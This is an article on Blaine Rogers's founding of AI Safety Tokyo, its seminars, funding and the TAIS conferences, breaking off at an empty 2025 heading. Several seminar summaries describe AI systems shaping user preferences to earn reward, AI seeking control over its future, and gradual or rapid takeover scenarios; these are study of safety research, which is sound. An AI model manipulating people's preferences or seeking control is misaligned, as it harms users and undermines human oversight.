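# Blaine Rogers and AI safety community building in Japan

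## Who Blaine Rogers is and what existed in Japan before AI Safety Tokyo

AI safety is research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Much of the technical work is called alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its designers actually have. Field-building means bringing people, institutions and money into a research field. Field-builders may never write a research paper themselves, but they find people who might and give them somewhere to meet, something to read and, if possible, a way to earn a living in the field.

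Blaine William Rogers, a machine-learning engineer, founded AI Safety Tokyo (also written AI Safety 東京) in January 2023 as a volunteer group built around a regular seminar. He then co-organised the Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS), which first met in Tokyo in April 2024. His case is of interest because he started without a grant in a country with many AI researchers but very few people working on alignment, and because he published figures on how it went.

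### Career and the founding of the group

Most of the record of Rogers's career comes from a funding application that AI Safety Tokyo posted on Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects. Rogers wrote it after the group's first year to seek retroactive funding for that year. The application is a cheerful sales pitch in which he argues that he must have been qualified to start the group because he tried it and it worked.

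By his account, he began with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics and four years' experience as a machine-learning engineer. At Five, a European autonomous-vehicle startup, he regularly hosted reading groups on machine learning, the closest thing in his earlier career to his later work in Tokyo. He had also done a lot of science communication, including essays, talks to crowds and an appearance on children's television. He speaks Japanese at level N2, the second-highest of the five levels of the standard proficiency test. But he put more weight on being in Japan, where he could knock on people's doors and invite them to lunch.

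Visa problems kept Rogers from seeking funding at the start, so he paid for the first year himself. The aim was to build an AI safety community in Tokyo from scratch. At its most ambitious, the plan was for the group to become the AI safety hub for Asia, finding talented people and sending them wherever they could do the most good. The group's main activity was a weekly *benkyoukai* (勉強会), or study group.

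Rogers also gave three outside talks in that first year and tailored each to its audience. At the Shibaura Institute of Technology, he took undergraduates through the mathematics behind large language models, the systems that produce text in products such as ChatGPT, and touched on safety. For Meritas Asia, he spoke to legal professionals about the intuitions behind generative AI, which uses of it are more or less risky, and how to work around the models' unreliability in a legal career. Going by these descriptions, both talks included some caution about AI, but neither focused on machines escaping human control.

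Rogers gave the third talk, at TEDxOtemachi, to the general public on 11 March 2023, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4. AI Safety Tokyo announced it as a talk on large language models and "why they can't (yet) be trusted". The "yet" limits the claim to the models of the day, the first generation of ChatGPT, and leaves open the possibility that later ones could be trusted.

AI Safety Tokyo's next public event that spring, *Conversational AI Safety*, was an afternoon of conversation about GPT-4. The group invited people to say how reliable they had found the model, and presented two quotations about it. In one, researchers suggested that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early, incomplete version of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with roughly human breadth of ability. In the other, OpenAI warned that the model could write convincing but subtly false text, and that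 its safeguards remained brittle in some cases. Both can be true, and together they make a decent argument for withholding trust, because as a model gets better at sounding right, readers lose the usual signs that it is wrong.

### Noeon Research and the return to Britain

Rogers works for Noeon Research, an AI company with headquarters in Tokyo and about 30 staff. On a job board for developers in Japan, Noeon describes its product as a "graph-neuro-symbolic" system with general capabilities. Most current AI consists of neural networks, which learn patterns from data and store them as numbers that people find hard to interpret. Symbolic AI, the older tradition, applies explicit rules to explicit statements. Noeon wants to combine the two through a graph of labelled items and links, in which every item has a declared type that restricts how it can fit together with others.

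The system turns a problem described in ordinary language into a formal ontology, an explicit account of the things in the problem and the relations between them. It then translates the ontology into input for a solver, a program that searches for an answer satisfying a set of constraints. If a hospital needed a rota, for example, the nurses, the shifts and the rule that nobody works two nights running would each become an item or a link in the graph. A manager who disliked the result could trace it back to the rule responsible. Noeon says people can inspect, audit and reverse every step.

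That is also the company's safety case. It says it concentrates on interpretability, the ability of people to see how a system reaches its outputs, "in order to unlock capabilities safely". Noeon is trying to build a general AI system, so its interest in safety is partly an interest in making its own product acceptable. This will not reassure readers who think the world should slow down on general AI, though those who think somebody will build it anyway may prefer a design that people can check. The description is recruitment copy, and it would take testing to find out whether every step stays legible when the problem is large and messy.

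The company Noeon and the volunteer group AI Safety Tokyo overlapped a good deal. AI Safety Tokyo's undated list of members and honoured guests lists Rogers as Noeon's Research Communications Officer. It also includes Noeon's chief executive, Andrei Krutikov, and Kaitlan Melone, who handled operations and recruitment there. Noeon has also co-organised every TAIS.

Rogers moved back to the UK in late 2024. In a later update on the Manifund page, he wrote that AI Safety Tokyo had survived "a soft change in leadership", and the group now has a volunteer director, Esa Koskinen. Rogers stayed involved. AI Safety Tokyo's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, the notice for a spring 2025 seminar, lists him as the founder and as the presenter of new interpretability research from the AI company Anthropic. In May 2026, at TAIS in Oxford, he moderated a panel on safety and AI reasoning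 that included Krutikov. The programme, Technical AI Safety Conference's *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2026*, lists his affiliation as Noeon Research and gives no job title.

### Was he the only one?

In the funding application for AI Safety Tokyo, Rogers says that he began as the only person in Japan inclined to work on AI safety, though he adds that this was to his knowledge and based on "some light research". If he was right, nearly everything that followed in Tokyo might trace back to him, but some of it would have happened anyway if others were already at work.

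In a 2026 funding appeal, Koskinen dates the first AI safety gatherings in Japan to 2018 but does not name any. Events there that covered AI safety go back at least to 10 and 11 October 2017, when a research centre at the University of Tokyo hosted a symposium on AI and society at Toranomon Hills, a Tokyo office tower. *AI & Society Symposium* (2017), a report from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, puts the attendance in the hundreds and lists AI safety among the topics.

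One of the speakers was Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, who gave an overview of the field's research problems and of her own team's recent papers. Krakovna (2017), in *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium*, written up for the Future of Life Institute, found Japanese researchers more willing than Western ones to discuss human-level AI and consciousness. Most people there cared more about near-term ethics, she thought, but they were curious about the long-term problems too. Her panel took up the question of whether long-term problems distract from near-term ones, and concluded that both deserve work. (Nearly nine years later she sat on the panel that Rogers moderated in Oxford.)

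A smaller meeting followed on 12 October, with around 100 people, more than half of them from Japan and nearby countries. The University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* lists discussion topics including the technical challenge of keeping AI "aligned with human values" and the next steps for building a community in Japan around beneficial AI. That second topic brought the meeting closer than the earlier one to the field-building Rogers would attempt five years later with AI Safety Tokyo. Araya, a Tokyo company working on AI and neuroscience, was one of the organisers, and its chief executive, Ryota Kanai, helped to open and close the day.

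In March 2023, Araya and Conjecture, an AI safety company based in London, held the Japan AI Alignment Conference (JAC 2023). Conjecture's announcement said that the event would explain the problem of controlling AI to Japanese researchers, suggest new research directions to them, and expose Western researchers to different ideas. The hosts planned for 30 to 40 people and got 65, with 21 from the West, 27 from Japan and 17 online. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports that 91% of survey respondents would recommend the conference to a friend, and that nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned something about alignment. But participants who already knew the subject probably made no progress on their research, and one Western attendee found the event no help at all. Language was one obstacle, since the word "alignment" translates poorly into Japanese.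 A deeper obstacle was a widespread expectation, which Conjecture linked to Buddhist and Shinto ideas, that a superintelligent machine would be conscious and well-disposed by default. A senior researcher from RIKEN, a national research institute, thought it obviously impossible to control such a machine but possible to live alongside one. Conjecture was unsure whether a few bright students and companies would chat about alignment for a while and contribute little, or whether the conversation would grow and produce useful research.

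By the time of the post-mortem on JAC 2023, a Slack channel for alignment in Japan had nearly 150 members, and Araya had hired at least one researcher to work on the subject full-time. The AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a Japanese non-profit that works largely in Japanese, also grew out of the conference. Its leaders had their own history in the subject. Its chair, Koichi Takahashi (2024), named Kanai as co-founder in slides shown at a forum on AI governance. The directors include a second Araya researcher and Hiroshi Yamakawa, who chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a Japanese group that studies brain-inspired AI. Kanai and Yamakawa were both on the programme of JAC 2023. Kanai therefore connects the 2017 meeting, JAC and ALIGN, independently of Rogers. JAC also influenced TAIS. AI Safety Tokyo's *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo. It went really well* cites the complaint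 that JAC had offered little to experienced researchers as a reason to make sure that TAIS speakers got something out of the event.

Taken literally, Rogers's claim is wrong, as the timing of JAC alone shows. Conjecture reports about three months of preparation, with weekly calls to Araya throughout, so planning began around December 2022. Araya, a company in Tokyo, was therefore planning an alignment conference before AI Safety Tokyo existed. The conference opened on the day of Rogers's TEDx talk.

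More charitably, someone "inclined to work on AI safety" might mean someone ready to make a career of the specific problem that Western alignment researchers worry about, and such people were certainly scarce. Conjecture found that AI safety was discussed in Japan but that alignment had received very little attention. Conjecture and Araya's *Event details* likewise says that safety research in Japan and in the West developed mostly apart, and sets aside half an hour for an overview of the Japanese work. Light research by someone looking for the Western kind could easily have missed the Japanese work. Rogers also does not claim credit for everything that came later. In the same application, Rogers acknowledges JAC as well as a special session on alignment at an artificial-life conference in July 2023, an online study group in Japanese run by Masayuki Nagai of Effective Altruism Japan, and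 the Japanese-language talks of a Twitter commentator known as bioshok3.

Rogers can more safely claim to have made gatherings regular. Koskinen writes that they became much more regular and structured once AI Safety Tokyo existed. Koskinen runs the group and so isn't a neutral source, but the dates support the claim. The symposium at Toranomon Hills and JAC were two-day events held more than five years apart. By Rogers's count, AI Safety Tokyo held 47 study sessions in its first year.

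## The AI Safety Tokyo study group

Each *benkyoukai* covers one recent topic, usually a research paper or a policy change. AI Safety Tokyo aims the discussion at interested technical laypeople and assumes no knowledge of the field, since its members come from computer science, mathematics, physics, law and philosophy. It compares the meetings to seminars for "the intro-to-safety course that your university doesn't offer yet". In an older listing on the Effective Altruism Forum, the group says it wants to go much deeper than a TED talk and mentions social events about once a month.

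The sessions are in English. The group says so in Japanese, with some regret, at the top of its seminar page and refers Japanese speakers to ALIGN's study sessions instead. So from the start the study group drew on people in Tokyo who were comfortable discussing technical papers in English. In the first year these included staff from Google, Amazon and Rakuten, academics from the University of Tokyo and RIKEN, and visiting independent safety researchers. Four guests gave lectures, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of alignment research.

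### A session on changing preferences

The session of 11 September 2024 is a good example of the level of the group's discussions. Rogers based it on a paper he had found through a poster at ICML, a large annual machine-learning conference. He asked how an AI system should respect a person's preferences when it can change them. The announcement, AI Safety Tokyo's *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gives the example of Facebook's news feed. On this account, the algorithm learned that outrageous posts make people outraged, which makes them want more such posts. An algorithm trained to show people what they want to see then has an incentive to change their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

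The paper, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), has the same title as the session. It starts from a standard model, the Markov decision process, in which a system takes actions, the actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. The paper's version lets the reward function change too, partly in response to what the system does. "Maximise the reward" then becomes ambiguous, because somebody has to decide whether to use the person's reward function from before the change, after it, or at each moment along the way.

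A small example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a reader gives a week of calm articles 6 points and a week of outrage 3. One week of outrage permanently changes the reader's scores to 9 for outrage and 2 for calm. Ten weeks of calm articles then total 60 points, while ten weeks of outrage total 84, with 3 from the first week and 81 from the other nine.

The announcement lists four of the paper's eight possible answers. One is to satisfy the user's current preferences. If the feed scores each week by the reader's preferences that week and plans for all ten, it will choose outrage. If it plans only one week ahead, it will choose calm, by 6 points to 3, and the paper finds that changing the length of the planning horizon can partly help. Another answer is to satisfy the user's final preferences, on the theory that people get wiser. In the example this is worse, because the converted reader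 would give all ten weeks of outrage 9 points each.

The third answer is to use the preferences the user would have had if the system had done nothing. Assuming the reader's tastes would otherwise have stayed the same, that blocks the trick, because outrage now scores 30 and calm still scores 60. But the same rule would count against a music service that introduced opera to somebody who would never have come to like it alone. The last answer is to ignore the user's preferences and optimise a privileged set of values, such as "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Somebody would have to work out what those values are. Carroll, Foote and colleagues find that all eight options either push the system towards influence that people may not want or make it too cautious, and they suspect no straightforward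 solution exists.

The announcement also links the paper to three earlier sessions, which covered a way of detecting when a system has an incentive to control human preferences, a way of measuring how far its decisions depend on expected changes in those preferences, and AI systems whose own preferences change over time. Regular attendees were therefore getting something like a course, though a newcomer could still follow the news-feed example. Announcements record what the organisers presented for discussion, but not whether anyone had a good reply.

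### Topics and the move to monthly meetings

Other sessions covered topics far from reward functions. In June 2024 the group read a survey by Butlin, Long and colleagues that turns scientific theories of consciousness into a checklist for AI systems. The survey found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems and no obvious technical barrier to building one. According to the notice for the evening, *Is GPT conscious?*, the group would finish by asking whether consciousness was the right thing to worry about. That question was useful in Tokyo because many people at JAC 2023 had expected a superintelligent machine to be conscious and therefore kind.

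The group regularly discussed policy. In October 2024 it discussed a paper by Reuel, Soder and colleagues, who argue that governments keep writing AI rules that nobody yet has the technical means to carry out. In its notice for the session, *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, the group called itself one of the few in AI safety with both technical and legal expertise. Its membership list lends this some support, as it includes Harold Godsoe, a technology lawyer, and André Röhm, an associate professor of information physics at the University of Tokyo. The paper covered only the United States, the European Union and China, so the organisers suggested applying its method to Japan's draft AI law and its guidelines for business, which would have been a small piece of new research if the group did it.

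The group also questioned popular safety work. In November 2024 Röhm led *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, about a post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French organisation CeSIA. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally. The question in the session notice was whether such work is useless, even though it is tractable, easy to teach and easy to publish. In 2025 Yusuke Hayashi of ALIGN presented his theoretical research on why a generally intelligent system might seek control over its future. In May, Godsoe led a session on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds itself up and produces superintelligence within about three years. In June the group discussed *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a sudden takeover.

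By then the *benkyoukai* was monthly. Meetings became less frequent during 2024, and the group's calendar shows roughly when, although it is a selection and may leave some out. Ordinary seminars took place on 17 and 24 April, a week apart. Between then and 26 June, AI Safety Tokyo lists only one, a guest talk by Ram Rachum on dominance hierarchies among AI agents, plus two sessions of a separate *ML Benkyoukai* on general machine learning. Listed seminars were three weeks apart in July and five weeks apart from August.

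The group does not say why it stopped meeting weekly. Rogers's return to Britain near the end of the year came too late to be the cause. Seminars for business people may have displaced the study group in the spring, since the calendar lists seven of them between 7 May and 25 June and almost no ordinary meetings. But weekly meetings did not resume after the last listed business seminar on 9 July. In a 2025 update to the funding application, Rogers wrote that the group lacked people with time and energy for big projects more than it lacked money. A shortage of volunteers' time would explain both the spring gap and the less frequent meetings afterwards, though this is a guess.

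### The business seminars

The business series was a collaboration with the AI Industry Foundation, which Rogers later described as short-lived. By his count, 14 seminars reached another 31 people with less technical material on AI safety. Some of the material was hardly about safety. Rogers led the session of 23 April 2024, a survey of AI companies in Tokyo. AI Safety Tokyo's *AIIF Masterclass* (2024) advertised it as a guide to what Japan's growing AI industry meant for attendees' businesses. Guest speakers covered data governance and synthetic data, and another session dealt with Japan's copyright rules.

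Rogers's seminar of 7 May was more about safety in the everyday sense. It drew on an experiment in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave 758 management consultants realistic tasks, with or without access to GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants who used it worked more productively and produced better results. On a task beyond its abilities, they were less likely to get the right answer. AI Safety Tokyo presented this to executives mainly as a lesson in leadership, comparing "centaurs", who divide the work between themselves and the AI, with "cyborgs", who mix the two throughout. The results are also a warning, because the two kinds of task can look equally hard, and a manager who cannot tell them apart will not know when the AI is making the staff's work worse.

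The figure of 31 is a little odd, because the AI Industry Foundation's *Japan's AI Frontier* shows 50 sign-ups for the July seminar alone, which was on Japan's plans to become the world's most AI-friendly nation. Rogers may have counted only attendees whom the study group had not already reached, and many people who register for free online events don't attend. His figure looks like the more cautious of the two.

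### Attendance

According to AI Safety Tokyo, the 47 sessions of the first year drew between 4 and 13 people each, with an average of 7. In all, 52 people attended, 31 of them more than once. Those averages imply about 329 attendances. Since 21 people came only once, the other 31 came about ten times each on average. Rogers had therefore built a steady core of 31 people, any one of whom had a roughly even chance of attending in a given month.

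The 2025 update reports 54 new people, 16 of whom came to more than one seminar. The share who returned fell from about 60% to 30%. Some of that drop is because recent newcomers had fewer chances to return. Somebody who first came in early 2023 had dozens of weekly sessions to return to within the year, while somebody who first came shortly before the update might have had one or two, a month apart. A fair comparison would use the share of each group who came back within, say, the next three sessions, but Rogers does not give that figure.

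He also puts the number of repeat attendees since the founding at 52, but 31 and 16 make 47. Probably five of the 21 people who came once in the first year came back later, which would make them repeat attendees overall but not new ones. He reports 13 regular members, defined as people who attended at least two of the last three seminars, and a reliable average of 7 attendees. Thirteen people attending twice makes 26 attendances, but three seminars of 7 make only 21. Either the latest seminars were busier than usual, at nearly nine people each, or somebody applied the definition loosely.

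Average attendance held steady, but the group was doing much less. Seven people once a month makes 84 attendances a year, about a quarter of the first-year total. New people were still coming to the *benkyoukai*, but they got far less of the repeated contact that had produced the original core.

### Four career changes

Rogers's strongest claim for the first year is that the group turned at least four mid-career academics and professionals into "HEAs", or highly engaged effective altruists. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and then do it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's local groups, uses "highly engaged" roughly for someone who cares about others impartially, thinks hard about how best to help them, and takes significant action to do so, usually through a career. The term describes commitment, so a person can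 qualify without having changed jobs.

Of the four people, one was working closely with ALIGN. Another had helped teach a course on AI governance run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, and was starting an organisation to share good safety practice among AI companies. The other two were at an earlier stage: one was investigating a move into safety research, and one was looking for engineering jobs on the safety teams of large AI companies. Later in the same application, Rogers refers to "actual career changes", which fits the first two much better than the others.

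It is also hard to say how much the group contributed to this. People who give up an evening a week to discuss AI safety are already unusually interested in it, and ChatGPT made the subject famous in 2023. ALIGN came out of JAC 2023. One member said in a testimonial that without Rogers's expertise and guidance they would have been much less interested in moving into AI safety. This is useful evidence because it concerns what would have happened otherwise, but it is one anonymous statement that the applicant chose. A funder could have learned more from dated notes on what members planned when they arrived and a check on the same people two years later. The 2025 update does not follow up on the four or add to them. It reports that many regulars want careers in safety but lack good opportunities in Japan.

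Koskinen, the present director, is the one later case that outsiders can see. He appears on the membership list as a software engineer. It is unclear what first drew him in, but the group gave him an existing organization to lead. He recently spent about 120 hours investigating the finances of AI safety work in Japan.

### The impact certificate

Rogers tried to raise money from this first year by selling an impact certificate. Manifund describes impact certificates as equity for charitable projects. Usually, a founder sells shares in a project before its outcome is known and spends the proceeds on the work. A philanthropist buys the shares at a higher price only if the project goes well, so the investors take the risk in return for a possible profit.

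Rogers had already done the work when he applied for a grant from the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. He says he ticked the box for a certificate because "why not". To price the certificate, he looked up what funders paid organisers of comparable groups. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, appeared to pay some university group organisers $60,000 to $95,000 a year, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had paid $60,000 to $90,000 under a similar programme. Rogers thought his group had done as well as the university groups he knew, and used the bottom of the range as his price.

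He then kept 99% of the shares, the most that Manifund allowed, and sold the other 1% for $600, based on his own valuation of the year at $60,000. At that valuation, each of the 329 attendances would have cost about $180, or each of the four reported career changes $15,000. $15,000 per career change would be cheap if the changes were real and the group caused them.

The application also asked how likely the project had been to succeed. Rogers began with a widely repeated statistic, for which he could find no proper source, that 30% of non-profits fail within ten years. If the yearly survival rate is constant, it is the tenth root of 0.7, or about 96%. But survival is a low bar, so he guessed that the group had had a 50% chance of getting anyone beyond his immediate friends to turn up and stay, and a 20% chance of doing as well as it actually did. He admitted that he had made up the last number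 and was poorly calibrated in general.

In an ordinary certificate, that number would matter a great deal. If success is worth $60,000, failure is worth nothing and the chance of success is 20%, an investor should pay no more than $12,000 for the whole project at the start. Here the number made no difference because, as Rogers pointed out, the first year's results were now 100% certain.

Several commenters objected to the price. Saul Munn said he would have been much keener at a valuation of $20,000 or even $5,000, and would probably have bought more. His $50 bought less than 0.1% of the project at Rogers's valuation, but would have bought 1% at $5,000. Alyssa Riceman thought the work valuable but did not invest, because she doubted that a grantmaker would later pay enough for her to profit. Rogers replied that he had chosen the minimum so that Manifund's website would display the going rate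 for an organiser, and that he did not know much about how the site worked. He asked whether he should have put all the shares on sale at the lowest possible price.

Munn was also wary of what he called double retroactive funding. Other projects on the market would receive money for results once, when a philanthropist bought the shares. Rogers would receive it twice, first from investors for a year that was already over, and then from the philanthropist for the shares he still held. Munn wasn't sure whether this was bad, and gave his $50 anyway to encourage others. Rogers agreed that the certificate was a poor fit. The project was already over, so investors could bet only on whether a funder would buy the certificate from them at a markup. He said he had kept 99% of the shares to limit the problem. This limited the sums involved, but it also meant that the sale repaid very little of what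 he had spent.

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, bought enough shares to bring the sale up to its minimum. He respected the dedication weekly sessions required, and said he wanted to support the work whether or not a larger funder bought the shares, which makes his purchase close to a donation. He was also impressed by the forthcoming TAIS, which two people with Manifund money to give away planned to attend. The conference was part of the group's second year, so Chen was partly paying for something outside the period the certificate covered.

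The hardest objection came from a commenter called Jason, who asked how much of the first year's value was due to Rogers personally and warned that funders could end up paying for the same result several times. Suppose a conference is worth $100,000 and would not happen if either of its two organisers dropped out. Each can truthfully claim to have made a difference of $100,000. If both sell certificates on that basis, funders pay $200,000, twice what the conference is worth.

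Rogers first answered that dividing the credit was the funder's job, and that every impact market has this problem. If one team invents cheap lab-grown meat while another wins animal-welfare laws that make ordinary meat expensive, nobody can easily say which of them reduced meat-eating. He then said that, apart from what he had explicitly credited to others, all the successes in the application were fairly attributable to his work, including the number of sessions, the newly engaged people and the existence of TAIS 2024. Luis Costigan, who had been involved with the group, vouched for this and disclosed that Rogers was a friend.

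Rogers's answer is convincing for the sessions, since he started, ran and paid for them. The career changes also depended on the people who made them and on what else they read and heard that year. TAIS is the weakest item on his list because the application describes the conference as a collaboration with Noeon Research, which could also have sold a certificate for it.

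## The Technical AI Safety Conference, from Tokyo to Oxford

The *benkyoukai* mostly connected people within Tokyo, and TAIS was an attempt to connect them with safety researchers from abroad. AI Safety Tokyo's report on the first conference, which Rogers posted on 18 July 2024, lists four goals. The organisers wanted to show Japanese researchers new to the field how people do technical safety research, let established researchers share ideas, earn a good international reputation for AI Safety Tokyo and Noeon Research, and make TAIS a "Schelling conference" for technical safety.

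The term comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people coordinate without talking to each other. Two strangers who must meet in New York but cannot arrange a place might both go to Grand Central Station because each expects the other to go there. Likewise, researchers attend a Schelling conference because they expect other researchers to attend. A new conference has no such expectation behind it, so its organisers need another way to attract people. Noeon's money helped. *Last call for submissions for TAIS 2024!* (2024) offered to cover travel and accommodation for authors whose presentations were accepted, and entry was free for everyone.

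### The choice of topics

*Announcing TAIS 2024*, from November 2023, lists eight areas of work. Mechanistic interpretability and scalable oversight were already staples of the field. Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check directly. Causal incentive analysis uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what a system has reason to influence. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, and argumentation is the formal study of how claims support or defeat one another. The organisers also invited work on emergent agentic phenomena, or goal-directed behaviour that arises from simple parts without anyone designing it, and work that applies the physics of heat and large numbers of particles to computation.

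The remaining area, singular learning theory, comes from the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. It deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings produce the same behaviour. Take a toy model that multiplies its input by one adjustable number, *a*, and then by another, *b*. If the right output is always zero, every pair in which either number is zero fits perfectly, and on a graph those pairs form two crossing lines. Ordinary statistical theory assumes a single best point, so it doesn't apply here. Its complexity penalty for this model would be log *n* for *n* data points, half of that for each adjustable number. In Watanabe's theory the leading term of the penalty is half as large, so the model behaves like a simpler one. Safety researchers hope to use the same mathematics to detect when a network's internal structure changes during training, an approach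 called developmental interpretability.

The organisers chose some of these subjects because, they argued, people outside Japan often overlook Japanese specialists in singular learning theory, collective and emergent behaviour, consciousness and artificial life (the study of software, robots and other artificial systems that behave like living things). They particularly encouraged submissions from artificial-life researchers who would not otherwise have considered a safety conference. This was a sensible way to recruit in a country with few alignment researchers, because it gave local scientists something to teach the visitors.

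"Overlooked" was only partly right for singular learning theory, because by early 2024 a Western group, Timaeus, was building a research programme on it. *Timaeus's First Four Months* records a four-day workshop with collaborators at the University of Amsterdam, a week-long conference in Oxford, and talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Two members of Timaeus, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, then spoke at TAIS, so the Tokyo audience heard about one of the conference's Japanese specialities at least partly from Western visitors.

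### What happened in April 2024

TAIS 2024 took place on 5 and 6 April at a conference hall in Odaiba, on Tokyo Bay. It had 18 talks, and the organisers published no formal proceedings, so authors could publish the same work elsewhere. AI Safety Tokyo names nine of the 19 speakers in its report, including Hoagy Cunningham of Anthropic, Noah Siegel of DeepMind and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Of those nine, only Manuel Baltieri of Araya came from a Japanese institution.

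The organisers received 25 submissions and judged 19 relevant. They offered talks to five authors and poster slots to the other 14, but only seven posters appeared, two without their authors. Fazl Barez and Alex Spies shared the prize for best poster. Barez's poster was about language models that regain a concept after researchers remove it, which complicates efforts to make models safe by deleting dangerous knowledge. Spies's poster was about how a network trained on mazes represents them internally.

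In all, 105 people came, including the speakers, below the limit of 150 in the original announcement. The live streams had about 400 different viewers but never more than 18 at once, so most of the online audience watched only briefly.

After the conference, 68 of the 105 people who attended in person answered a survey. That is a response rate of 65%, but the organisers report 58%. They may have divided by the number of people they had expected, since 58% would fit an audience of about 117. The organisers warn that people who disliked the event may have been less likely to reply.

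Fifteen of the 19 speakers gave feedback, and 13 of them said that taking part had been worth both the preparation and whatever else they could have done with the time. The organisers add that even if every speaker who didn't reply was dissatisfied, "at least 70%" found it worthwhile. The correct figure is 68%, which is slightly lower but still respectable for a worst case. The organisers had expected the most prestigious speakers to get the least from the event, but found no such trend. They measured prestige by the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. With 15 responses, only a very strong trend would have been detectable.

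New collaborations were rarer than the organisers had hoped. They report that 45% of attendees met a new research collaborator, or about 31 people if the figure describes the 68 who replied. If nobody else met one, that is about 30% of the whole audience. People with a high h-index were much less likely to report a new collaborator, perhaps because they already had plenty. Meeting a possible collaborator also doesn't guarantee that the two will finish any research together, and the organisers thought it too early to say what would result.

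When asked what they wanted more of the following year, 60% of respondents chose structured networking, 40% chose unstructured networking, and 30% chose lectures. One wrote that the conversations had been by far the most useful part. Another wanted an extra day or two for people to meet.

### Did it reach Japanese newcomers?

The organisers concluded that they had "certainly" achieved the first three goals and that the fourth remained to be seen. The evidence is strongest for the second goal, sharing ideas among established researchers. Everyone who answered reported learning something new, which is a low bar, but the speakers' view that the trip was worth their time is stronger evidence. At JAC 2023, by contrast, participants who already knew the subject had got little out of the event.

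A survey of attendees is weak evidence about the third goal, international reputation, because people who thought poorly of the conference had no reason to attend. The list of speakers and the publicity beforehand are better evidence, although Noeon's travel money must have helped attract the speakers. When Austin Chen bought shares in the group's impact certificate, one reason he gave was that Scott Alexander had mentioned the conference on his blog, *Astral Codex Ten*.

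The first goal was to show the practice of safety research to *Japanese* researchers *new to the field*, and the published figures fall short on this. Of the people surveyed, 26 called themselves new to AI safety. They had no more trouble following the talks than the experts did, and were just as likely to find a collaborator. They were the only people to give neutral satisfaction ratings, but also the most likely to be highly satisfied. The conference seems to have worked for most of the newcomers who came.

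But only 20% of attendees were native Japanese speakers. Most attendees lived in Japan, but most were not Japanese nationals. If the 20% refers to survey respondents, it amounts to about 14 people, and the organisers do not report how many of them were among the 26 newcomers. If they were as likely to be new as the other respondents, about five were, and some of those might not have been researchers. The organisers could have settled most of this by cross-tabulating answers they apparently already had.

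In his 2025 update on Manifund, posted for AI Safety Tokyo, Rogers writes that the first two conferences connected new safety researchers in Japan with established ones in the West. He names the Japanese government's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), the University of Tokyo, Nihon University, the Shibaura Institute of Technology, the National Institute of Informatics and RIKEN. These are good institutions for anyone trying to reach Japanese scientists, so the conferences probably didn't fail completely at the first goal. However, Rogers gives no numbers, and a researcher at RIKEN may be a foreigner who already reads alignment papers.

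The one well-documented connection with a Japanese organisation came through Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors. Kidd spoke at TAIS and met people from ALIGN there. He later gave ALIGN an online talk on building the field and took questions from its director, Hiroshi Yamakawa. But ALIGN's leaders were already working on alignment, so they weren't the newcomers the first goal was meant to reach. MATS had no participants from Japan at the time of the talk.

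Rogers's report offers two explanations for the low Japanese share. The first is that Japanese speakers who would not have enjoyed two days of English may have stayed at home. The organisers had considered simultaneous translation into Japanese but found it too expensive. The second is that AI safety is so much more popular in the West that there is more interest in it among foreigners in Japan than among the Japanese, even though foreigners are only about 2% of the population.

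The second explanation requires a very large difference in interest. Suppose that of every 100 attendees, 20 were Japanese, 40 were foreigners living in Japan and 40 came from overseas. Foreign residents would then have been nearly a hundred times as likely to attend as Japanese people. Some of that gap must exist because many foreign residents of Tokyo work in technology and because the organisers announced the event on English-language forums. Still, Ryuichi Maruyama of ALIGN gave Rogers's explanation some support when he told Kidd that few people in Japan were highly interested in alignment.

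A public event at the University of Tokyo a week before TAIS suggests otherwise. Tokyo College's *International Trends in AI Safety and Governance* (2024) reports about 30 people in the room and 178 online, on a Thursday morning. The event covered more than technical alignment, and the figures don't separate Japanese participants from foreign ones. But they suggest that a Japanese university could draw a decent audience for AI safety, at least when the event also covered governance.

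In the survey, 80% of attendees said they spoke technical English. The organisers found this reassuring, but people who couldn't follow technical English had little reason to come, so the figure mainly reflects who was willing to attend a conference in English. Attendees with weaker English found the talks harder to understand but were about as satisfied as everyone else. The organisers attributed this to networking, since around 45% of attendees could hold a conversation in Japanese. They may well be right, but it is a poor result for the first goal, because attendees who couldn't follow the talks learned rather little about how safety research is done.

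The organisers did try to reach Japanese speakers by translating their website and press releases and writing directly to many universities and media outlets. But at least one translation contained errors. Volunteers at Effective Altruism Japan translated AI Safety Tokyo's bilingual notice for the conference, *TAIS 2024*. They rendered singular learning theory as 単独学習理論, roughly "solo learning theory", instead of the usual 特異学習理論, and "emergent" behaviour with 緊急, a word for emergencies. A Japanese specialist in either subject could have read the notice without realising that the organisers wanted to hear from them. One bad notice can't explain why four-fifths of the audience was non-native, but it shows how easily a volunteer group working mainly in English could fail to reach the people it most wanted.

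### One afternoon in 2025

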